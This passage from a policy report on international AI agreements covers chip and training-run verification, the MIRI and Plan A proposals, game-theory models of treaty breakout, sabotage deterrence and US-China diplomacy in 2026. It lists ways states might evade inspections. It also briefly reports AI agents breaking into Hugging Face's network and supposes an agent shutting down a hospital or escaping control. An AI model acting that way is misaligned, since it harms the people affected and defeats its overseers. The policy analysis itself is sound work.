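| Data centres | Power consumption, intelligence, short-notice inspections | Use a small or well-hidden site |
| Training runs | Power and network measurements, records of the work done, reruns | Disguise training as ordinary use of a model |
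| Research | Interviews, whistleblowers, lists of approved methods | Have a small group work on banned ideas |

Chips are the best place to start checking, because they are expensive and few companies can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher et al., 2025) compares two ways of checking that declared chips stay where they are. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and put up cameras. States could start this immediately, but they would have to let foreign inspectors in. Alternatively, built-in hardware could report each chip's location, which would require fewer visits. Scher and colleagues don't think states can rely on remote checks yet, because an owner whose chips are in an unknown place could refuse to update the chips' software.

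Inspectors would need to know what chips are being used for as well as where they are, because the chips used to answer customers' questions can also be used to train a new model. *Article VII* of a draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists several ways to check this use. Inspectors would measure power, heat and network traffic, and operators would declare what each group of chips had been used for. The inspectors could then rerun some of that work on their own machines and compare the results.

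Inspectors can catch a cheat by rerunning only a sample of the declared work. If 1% of that work is false, rerunning 300 randomly chosen pieces gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece. The same calculation can give slightly different results each time, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, which a cheat might exploit. Inspectors may also want to wipe the machines' memory regularly, so that nobody can build up secret work in spare capacity. In an initial test, the firm Amodo Design reportedly needed about 24 hours to wipe one rack of computers and still left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

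Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. *Article V* of the same draft treaty estimates that retrofitting existing chips for monitoring would take one to two years, provided inspectors are already tracking them. Until then, an agreement would depend on human inspectors.

Research is harder to check than hardware. Scher and colleagues think it can be checked because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The group that could lead a secret project is much smaller. According to *Article IX* of the draft treaty, David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge amount of compute. Intelligence agencies could keep track of 150 people, but a state that wanted to cheat might only have to recruit a few of them.

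Several imperfect methods can work well together. If three independent methods each have a 50% chance of missing a breakout, all three will miss it only one time in eight. Combining methods helps less if they share a weakness, and most of them do because they start from a list of known sites.

### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Inspectors who account for 98.5% of a country's chips may still miss enough to train a powerful model. Suppose a country has computing power equal to a million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and hides 1.5% of it. At half their theoretical speed, those 15,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about a day and a half. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest in 2025, would take them two years.

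A much smaller stock of chips could also become dangerous if algorithms keep improving. Sixteen H100s would need nearly 2,000 years for the larger run. But figures cited by Scher and colleagues suggest that better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for seven years, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about 11 months.

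Because algorithms keep improving, limits on hardware alone would have to get stricter every year, and inspectors would eventually have to check home computers. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which is roughly two years' progress at once. An agreement that limits only chips could therefore fail with little warning even if everyone obeys it.

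### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their agreement has four main restrictions:

- Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model.
- Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones are free.
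- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Members ban research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

People could keep using existing models, and specialised AI such as self-driving cars would be exempt. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and possibly sanctions. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could disrupt its project.

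Critics think the 16-chip limit is too low. With a limit of 64 chips, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would still take about 500 years, or 50 if algorithms became ten times as efficient. The higher limit would not affect universities and small companies, but it would depend even more on the research ban.

The research ban also worries people who fear authoritarian government, since states would have to track scientists and their work. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, but they consider the present course worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a good reply to people who expect superintelligence soon, but it gives everyone else little reason to accept the surveillance.

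The agreement may also be too permissive. It leaves the chips intact, so a country that openly abandoned the agreement could start training immediately. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version so that people could keep using existing AI.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, is a scenario that the group recommends but doesn't predict. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on its release in July. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, without which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. They let AI advance under common limits, pause its development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

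Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both can inspect. Companies still train and sell models there, but only up to a capability limit that rises at the same rate in both countries. Eventually the chips carry software that lets either government stop them, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

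During the pause, vast numbers of AI systems as capable as the best human experts work on alignment in heavily guarded data centres. Alexander thinks China would agree to the deal because it has similar fears about AI and, since it is losing the race, would welcome an enforced tie.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. It expects that a military project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, even if China had built it under a hydroelectric dam. Its members disagreed about how such a project would go and remain very uncertain.

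The two designs differ mainly in when they stop and for how long:

| | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| When AI progress stops | As soon as possible, before AI can automate AI research | In 2035, at the level of top human experts |
| How long the stop lasts | Possibly decades | Five years |
| Research on better algorithms | Banned | Public, with measures to slow it |
| Who works on alignment | Mostly people | Mostly AI systems |

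Alexander's main argument against a very long halt is that agreements between rivals tend to collapse. He adds that training gets cheaper every year, and that delaying AI also delays its help with other dangers. The AI Futures Project still calls a longer shutdown a serious proposal that might be better than its own.

Plan A has the opposite weakness. It stops AI development so close to superintelligence that anyone who broke out in 2036 would need little further progress to reach it. A breakout from the MIRI agreement would start from much weaker AI.

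The military value of hidden chips also differs between the two designs. Under Plan A, legal computing keeps growing, so 100,000 secret chips would give a state little advantage over rivals that had many more. After a long shutdown, they might be decisive. Scher and colleagues focus on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Which measure matters depends on the danger, because a state with a small share of the world's chips probably can't win an arms race but may be able to build an AI that nobody can control.

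*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains at length how each government would see what the other is doing, but not how the two would make decisions. Suppose American assessors think a new model is safe and Chinese assessors don't. Either government can block progress if both must agree to raise the limit, but the limit does little to restrain them if one can raise it alone. The same problem arises when a count finds 2,000 chips missing and officials must decide whether the cause is a clerical error or a secret project.

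In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic warned that open research might produce an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware, and wanted strict limits on what researchers may publish. The group replied that Plan A already slows work on algorithms, and that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other noticing. Publishing it would let far more people run it. Neither secrecy nor publication offers much protection once the algorithm exists, which favours stronger limits on the research itself.

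### Why an agreement may have a clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long a pause between two countries could last before one of them had too little time to respond to a breakout. The paper extends the takeoff model that Gan used for three racing companies.

One country leads the other by six months. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes about 11% of the gap each month and initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

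A simpler version, in which the follower's own research goes at a steady speed, shows why. Let *δ* be the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and let *u* be the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. The catch-up time is

ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*.

If *δ* is 0.133 and *u* is 3.9, this comes to 12 months, although the follower was only six months behind.

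Now suppose both countries pause. The gap between them stays the same, but compute keeps doubling every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more chips, so it catches up faster. This shortens the response window, the time the leader has to act before the breakout becomes decisive.

Each country compares four outcomes, whose values Gan chose for illustration:

- If both comply, each gets 2.5.
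- If both race, each gets 1.0.
- If one country breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time, it gets 3.2.
- The country that waited gets 0.6.

Monitoring reveals a breakout at an average rate of *m* findings a month. If this happens within the response window *w*, the other country restarts its own programme, and both get 1.0. The chance of a finding in time is 1 − exp(−*mw*). A breakout therefore doesn't pay if

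*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/*w* ≈ 0.383/*w*.

With a window of 12 months, *m* has to be about 0.383/12, or 0.032. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race, so *m* can be at most about 0.0556. The agreement can therefore hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
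|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the agreement is worth less to each country than the 1.0 it would get from racing. At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but neither country would want to pay for enough of them.

Other assumptions move that date a long way:

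| Change from the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower also commits to as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Restarting takes two months after the alarm | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It can't start |

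The safety commitment helps by making the pause less dangerous. In the example, it lowers the risk of disaster while both countries comply from 10% to 6.8%. Each country then gains more by complying, so it has less reason to attempt a breakout and will pay more for inspections. The 31.8 months with cheaper monitoring is the end of the period the model covers. A breakout begun after that could not succeed before the proposed 36-month pause ends.

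Even when the agreement can hold, racing is still an equilibrium too, so the agreement will hold only if each country expects the other to comply.

### How much the clock can say about Plan A

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, well past every date in the table. This comparison overstates the problem for Plan A, because Gan assumes the follower can put its entire programme into a secret breakout, whereas under Plan A foreign inspectors would watch the data centres that hold nearly all of it. If the follower could use only the undetected 1.5% of its compute, the simpler formula gives a catch-up time of about 26 months instead of 12. This estimate is rough because it assumes that diffusion would be as fast as before. Control of the chip factories could also stop the hidden stock from growing, which would make catching up much slower.

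A government could also break out openly, by expelling the inspectors and using all its chips at once. Its rival would know immediately, so better detection wouldn't help. The rival would need to be able to restart its own AI development quickly or switch off the other government's chips.

Some of Gan's other assumptions make an agreement look easier than it would be. The monitoring in the example only has to make a breakout not worth attempting, and a 32% chance of catching it in time is enough for that. A government that tried anyway would have a 68% chance of success. To cut that to 10%, monitoring would have to be six times as intensive at the start of the pause, which is more than three times the level either country would pay for. A government that regards a successful breakout as a national catastrophe might not sign on those terms.

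The threat to restart may not be believable either. If Gan replaces the illustrative risks with those from the takeoff model, a race carries an 80% chance of disaster. A country that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race, so no amount of monitoring would deter a breakout. After six months of safety research, a race is less dangerous and the threat becomes believable. The agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

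The model also rests on the assumption that being overtaken at the frozen level of capability is a decisive loss. But in its calculation, a leader that waited through the whole pause would still be the first to build AI better than top human experts. If reaching that level first is what matters, the follower's breakout wouldn't be decisive. The dates therefore shouldn't guide a treaty. The more reliable, general point is that the visible gap between two countries can stay the same while the time to respond runs out.

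### When slowing down alone raises the risk

In the same model, a country that slows down by itself can make the world less safe. If both countries race, the chance of a disaster somewhere is 80%. Suppose the leader instead caps its monthly risk, slowing down whenever it would exceed the cap and moving the spare compute to safety research. The leader's own risk falls from 75% to 65%, but the risk for the world rises from 80% to 97%.

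A cap on monthly risk has most of its effect late in the takeoff period, when AI is most dangerous. While the leader waits, the follower catches up. The model assumes that the follower gains safety knowledge half as fast, so the world spends months with two very dangerous projects instead of one. The follower's contribution to the risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47.

Other kinds of restraint lead to much lower risk. If the leader pauses for 12 months at the beginning and continues its safety research, the risk for the world falls to 29%. If it puts 5% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety throughout, the risk is 41%. Extra time may be most useful to safety research late in the takeoff period, but that is also when a foreign rival can do the most harm by catching up.

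These results assume that the follower races at full speed whatever the leader does, and that it stops being dangerous once the leader finishes, perhaps because the leader can then protect everyone. If the follower instead keeps going after the leader finishes, the risk from racing is 99%, and the leader's 12-month pause only reduces it to 94%. A 24-month pause by both countries would leave a risk of 79%, compared with 7% under the original assumption. In that case, an agreement would also have to cover what happens after the pause.

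Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is more optimistic about slowing down first. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to do the same, because Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing American companies would slow China too. Gan's model partly supports him, since most of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. But the follower's own research continues, so China would have to agree before the American lead was gone.

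### Sharing with the laggard

A follower has less reason to break out if complying gives it much of what it hoped to win. In what Stafford and Trager call the IAEA solution, the leader shares technology and the follower stops competing. The name comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they aren't making weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explores how control over compute could help implement agreements modelled on nuclear institutions. Under Plan A, other countries would similarly follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

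In Gan's example, sharing can make the agreement last longer, but only up to a point. Suppose the leader gives the follower something worth 0.1 for as long as both comply, and loses the same amount itself. The agreement can then hold until about month 22 instead of month 18.9. With a gift worth 0.2, it can hold until about month 26. At 0.25 the agreement can't start at all, because the leader gains so little from it that it would rather break out.

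What the leader shares also matters. Access to finished AI services makes the follower richer without making it much better at building AI. Technical knowledge and chips make the follower less dependent on copying the leader, so it could catch up sooner. In Gan's example, a follower that relies entirely on its own research needs only six months to catch up, which is too short for any agreement at the original monitoring cost. Sharing the benefits of AI is therefore safer than sharing the means of building it. The follower may prefer the means, because the leader can cut off a service at any time but can't take back knowledge.

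### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that rival states could deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that tried to gain a dominant lead. The threat could replace an agreement or help enforce one. In Gan's game, a country that is caught breaking out still gets a payoff of 1.0 from the race that follows. If sabotage reduced that payoff to zero, the agreement could hold until about month 30 at the original monitoring cost.

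That calculation assumes the sabotage works and doesn't start a war. The attacker also has to know where the project is, so hidden data centres weaken this threat as well as inspections. If officials mistake an accounting error for a breakout, they might attack a country that has complied with the agreement. And a nuclear power may not believe anyone would dare to bomb its data centres.

The security that Plan A needs to stop AI systems from escaping would also make its data centres harder to attack. Plan A's software switch avoids this problem because it is built into the chips and can interrupt them without an attack. But hidden chips wouldn't have the switch, and a government could use it during an unrelated dispute to shut down much of its rival's economy. The switch would be safer if it could stop training but not existing services.

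### Deciding when to stop

A pause also needs to end in a way that doesn't encourage cheating. In Gan's example, inspectors wouldn't need to monitor the follower during a 12-month pause, because it couldn't catch up before the leader restarted. They would still need to monitor the leader, which doesn't have to catch up with anyone. The countries could renew the pause if inspectors first confirmed that nobody had advanced. Because compute keeps growing, each renewal would have to be shorter, with the first lasting about 8.6 months and the second 6.5.

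Short terms have a serious drawback, however. Finke points out that developers who expect an agreement to lapse will spend its last months preparing to speed up. A condition based on safety would be better in principle, but each candidate has problems:

- If the limits end after a period without serious AI accidents, anyone who wants to keep them can cause an accident. A quiet period with limits in place also says little about what would happen without them.
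- If a council of experts decides, governments may reject its view of how much risk is acceptable.
- If the limits end when researchers pass a technical test, companies will work towards passing the test whether or not it captures the danger.
- If the limits end when states create a joint AI project, any state whose participation is essential can keep them in place by refusing to join.

Finke therefore recommends settling the conditions later. For the first five years, the agreement would limit the compute used for training while a new organisation worked out what would make further development safe. The member states would have to accept the organisation's conditions, which would need to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.

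A state could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances if it gave four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to react before the newcomer could finish one. If no outsider could compete, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

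If the members can't accept any conditions after five years, they can agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end. This gives a lot of power to the member that cares least about safety, which can reject every condition, refuse the extension and be free to race. Finke suggests that approval by a chosen group of members could be enough to move to the next phase, which would stop a single state from blocking the conditions. But the group would have to include both the United States and China, since neither is likely to stay bound by terms it had voted against.

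## Have rival governments and companies begun to coordinate?

No two governments have agreed to limit how fast anyone develops AI. By late 2026 the United States and China had promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to keep talking, which is minimal cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic went further in one respect by pausing some of their training, but each decided alone and could restart at any time.

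### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for defusing serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

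If an American AI agent got out of control and shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick warning might stop Beijing from treating this as an attack, but Washington couldn't give one if the company hadn't told anybody. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when to pass reports to each other. Both may hesitate, since warning the other side that an agent broke into a network also reveals that the agent is capable of doing so.

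The next round of the dialogue was due by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. That would be a step towards shared testing standards, although the two governments could compare their tests without adopting the same ones.

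Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI but hadn't defined them. The next day he promised "joint guardrails", again without details. Bessent was more specific, describing an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

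The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz reported that China's foreign ministry named no limits on military systems. No written statement from the talks contains the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how it would work.

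News accounts of the summit describe the leaders' conversation but no separate session of the new dialogue, so it isn't clear whether the promised round took place. The military agreement is a declared limit of a kind, but it is unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. It also covers only how armies use AI, so a country could keep this promise and still race to build superintelligence.

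### The UN, the summits and the scientists

Larger groups of states have agreed on even less. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, points out that the UN generally can't override a government's wishes on technology. The UN also works by consensus, so its agreements tend to contain only what the least willing member will accept.

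A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the risks of AI, but it imposed no limits. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. Keeping that promise could require a company to slow down, but each company would set its own thresholds, and no one could penalise it for ignoring them.

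Scientists have found it easier to agree. The Singapore Consensus, which grew out of a 2025 conference, lists research priorities that specialists from both American and Chinese institutions support. It binds no government, but researchers don't need a treaty to work on the same problems. Rivals may also be more willing to adopt a safety method if their own scientists helped develop it.

### What the companies have promised

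In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities, and removed its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is how companies behave in the race models.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation, but Anthropic committed itself only to the first.

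Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to accept evaluators too, and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted that Amodei was right, according to the news agency ANI. But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

Only some of the companies' steps affected how fast they develop AI:

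| Step in 2026 | Effect on speed | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's new policy, February | Removes a promise to pause | Adds safety roadmaps and risk reports |
| OpenAI's pause, August | Stops some training for two weeks and holds up its largest planned run | Gives staff time to tighten controls |
| Anthropic's pause, August | Stops some riskier training for several weeks | Also halts outside cyber tests |
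| OpenAI's second pause, September | Stops training in which its most capable models use tools | Lasts until the company trusts its safeguards |
| Outside evaluators, September | None directly | Lets outsiders examine a company's work |
| White House Accord, September | None | Adds controls and audits |

The pauses show that companies will interrupt valuable work after a bad enough incident. They are weaker evidence of coordination, because neither company made its pause depend on what its rivals did. OpenAI had its own reasons to pause, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

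### Audits without a speed limit

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is the broadest agreement between companies so far. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia promised to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment. Each will have an internal team to check that these controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The agreement is voluntary and has no penalties.

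Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each company can still put as much compute into capability research as it likes and gains as much as before from finishing early. Audits could still lower the risk by leading companies to do more safety work, which helps in Gan's model even though they then race faster. But the companies promised controls and audits, not a particular amount of safety research. The accord mentions that Congress might later turn the promises into law, which would make the audits compulsory but still leave each company free to choose its speed.

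Audits might also help companies sustain slower development, as openness does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Gan notes that the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results, so a company may learn nothing about its rivals from their audits.

Going further could also get the companies into legal trouble. Their plan to meet regularly to set safety standards may already raise concerns under competition law, and an agreement to develop products more slowly would raise more. American officials weigh the benefits and harms of joint standards case by case. A limit set by the government would avoid much of this uncertainty. But all six signatories are American, so even a strict limit on them would leave Chinese developers free to continue.

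### Agreeing now to slow down later

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed a compromise between slowing down now and doing nothing. Governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too risky and set a threshold for each. If companies crossed a threshold, governments would give them incentives to move staff and compute from that research to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, making AI safer, or helping society withstand its effects.

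Under this proposal, AI might still advance much faster than it does today. The aim is to prevent the most dangerous acceleration, in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that new hacking or biological capabilities appear every week or every day. IFP isn't sure such an acceleration will happen. Anthropic's tests suggest that capabilities have been improving faster with its recent models, but Epoch AI's index showed no such change as of August 2026.

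The proposal's main attraction is that people can support it without agreeing on how likely the danger is. Suppose slowing down would reduce a country's growth by 10 units. An official who sees a 10% chance of crossing the threshold expects to lose only 1 unit by agreeing to the rule. A colleague who puts the chance at 80% expects to lose 8 units, but may also agree because they think preventing a disaster is worth much more.

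The harder part is keeping the promise once companies cross the threshold. By then the sceptical official faces the full loss of 10, and a rival may be close behind. Anthropic's old pledge had the same if-then form, and the company now makes an exception when it lacks a significant lead. States that made such a promise would face the same temptation unless each could check that the other was slowing down too.

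IFP therefore wants the United States to start work on verification now, including building a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully check. It also wants American officials to use the dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid capability growth. In addition, it recommends tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend the American lead. A longer lead would give the United States more time to be careful, but the controls could make Beijing less willing to cooperate. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures when Washington again restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

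### Is a binding deal out of reach?

Chatham House thinks a binding agreement is difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it wants, so it sees no reason to bind itself. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Governments everywhere know much less about the technology than the companies they would have to supervise.

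Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the current relationship allows. His reason is that America is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

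That belief is a problem for Plan A, the proposed deal described earlier. Its supporters expect China to accept an enforced tie because it is losing, but a government that thinks it is about to win has less reason to accept one. Trump doesn't want limits either. Around the time of the Shenzhen summit, he said the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, and Bessent said the agreement on military AI wouldn't affect the competition.

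These are good reasons to expect no treaty soon, but some of the obstacles are weaker than they look. Inspectors can count chips without seeing a model's parameters, so China's objection rules out only some kinds of verification, although foreigners would still have to enter its data centres. Money isn't a serious barrier for the United States. IFP asks for at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, which is tiny compared with what the companies spend.

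Interests also appear to be shifting. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, but two months later he announced joint ones. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) places this change amid growing technology outages in the United States and midterm elections in which voters from both parties opposed unlimited construction of data centres. Three days after the Shenzhen summit, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in an essay that people could lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development.

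So far, leaders have changed what they say more than what they do. Trump's guardrails are still unspecified, while the new chip restrictions are concrete. This change in rhetoric still matters if the two countries are in a trust game, but much less if either government would race regardless.

Chatham House expects serious rules to come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than coordinating. This may be right, but the European war games suggested that governments negotiate too slowly to help during a crisis. If a crisis is the best opportunity for an agreement, officials need a draft, trained inspectors and working equipment before it starts.

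### What happened with earlier dangers

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear facilities everywhere. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first, and it refused to let other countries punish violations without its consent. It was also building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. The plan failed largely because the Soviet Union, which was behind, would have had to accept inspections while the United States still had the bomb.

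An AI agreement could fail in the same way, since a pause would preserve the American lead while inspectors searched China for hidden chips. The imbalance is smaller this time, because China already has capable models and is only months behind. The two countries could also pause at the same time and inspect each other from the start, which would remove part of what the Soviets objected to.

The United States and the Soviet Union finally agreed to limit their missiles in 1972. By then each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so a few hidden missiles would have made little difference. Satellites also let each side count the other's missile silos without permission. These conditions hold only partly for AI. Satellites can spot a very large data centre but can't show what its chips are doing, and a small hidden project might matter a great deal if it produced superintelligence.

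Fear also helped the two governments cooperate. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which brought them close to nuclear war, they opened a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. The new AI incident channel resembles the hotline, so more could still follow even though it is modest. But the first limits on missiles came nine years after the hotline, and few people working on transformative AI expect to have that long.

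The 1972 agreement also had a gap. It restricted missile launchers but not warheads, so both sides put more warheads on each missile. A limit on chips could have a similar gap, because better algorithms could let developers get more from each permitted chip.

The same year, states agreed to ban biological weapons. This was comparatively easy because the United States had already abandoned its own programme, having decided that it didn't need such weapons when it had nuclear ones. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built up a huge weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992.

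As in biology, the same skills and equipment in AI serve peaceful and military purposes, which makes cheating easy to disguise. But governments expect enormous benefits from AI, which they did not expect from biological weapons in 1972. An AI treaty without verification would therefore be harder to reach than the Biological Weapons Convention was, and at least as tempting to break.

The most successful precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A few companies made most of these chemicals, and the largest producer, DuPont, was well placed to sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and members later created a fund to help poorer countries comply. It initially required only partial cuts, which members deepened as the evidence grew and alternatives improved.

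Advanced chips come from even fewer companies, so trade restrictions could put pressure on countries outside an AI agreement too. IFP's conditional approach also resembles the protocol, because governments could begin with mild rules and strengthen them later. But the chemicals had substitutes, whereas a state that wants to build transformative AI first has no safer way to get the advantage it expects. Governments in 1987 also had measurements of the ozone hole over Antarctica. Nobody can yet measure the chance that an advanced AI will escape control, which makes it easier for a government that wants to race to dismiss the danger.
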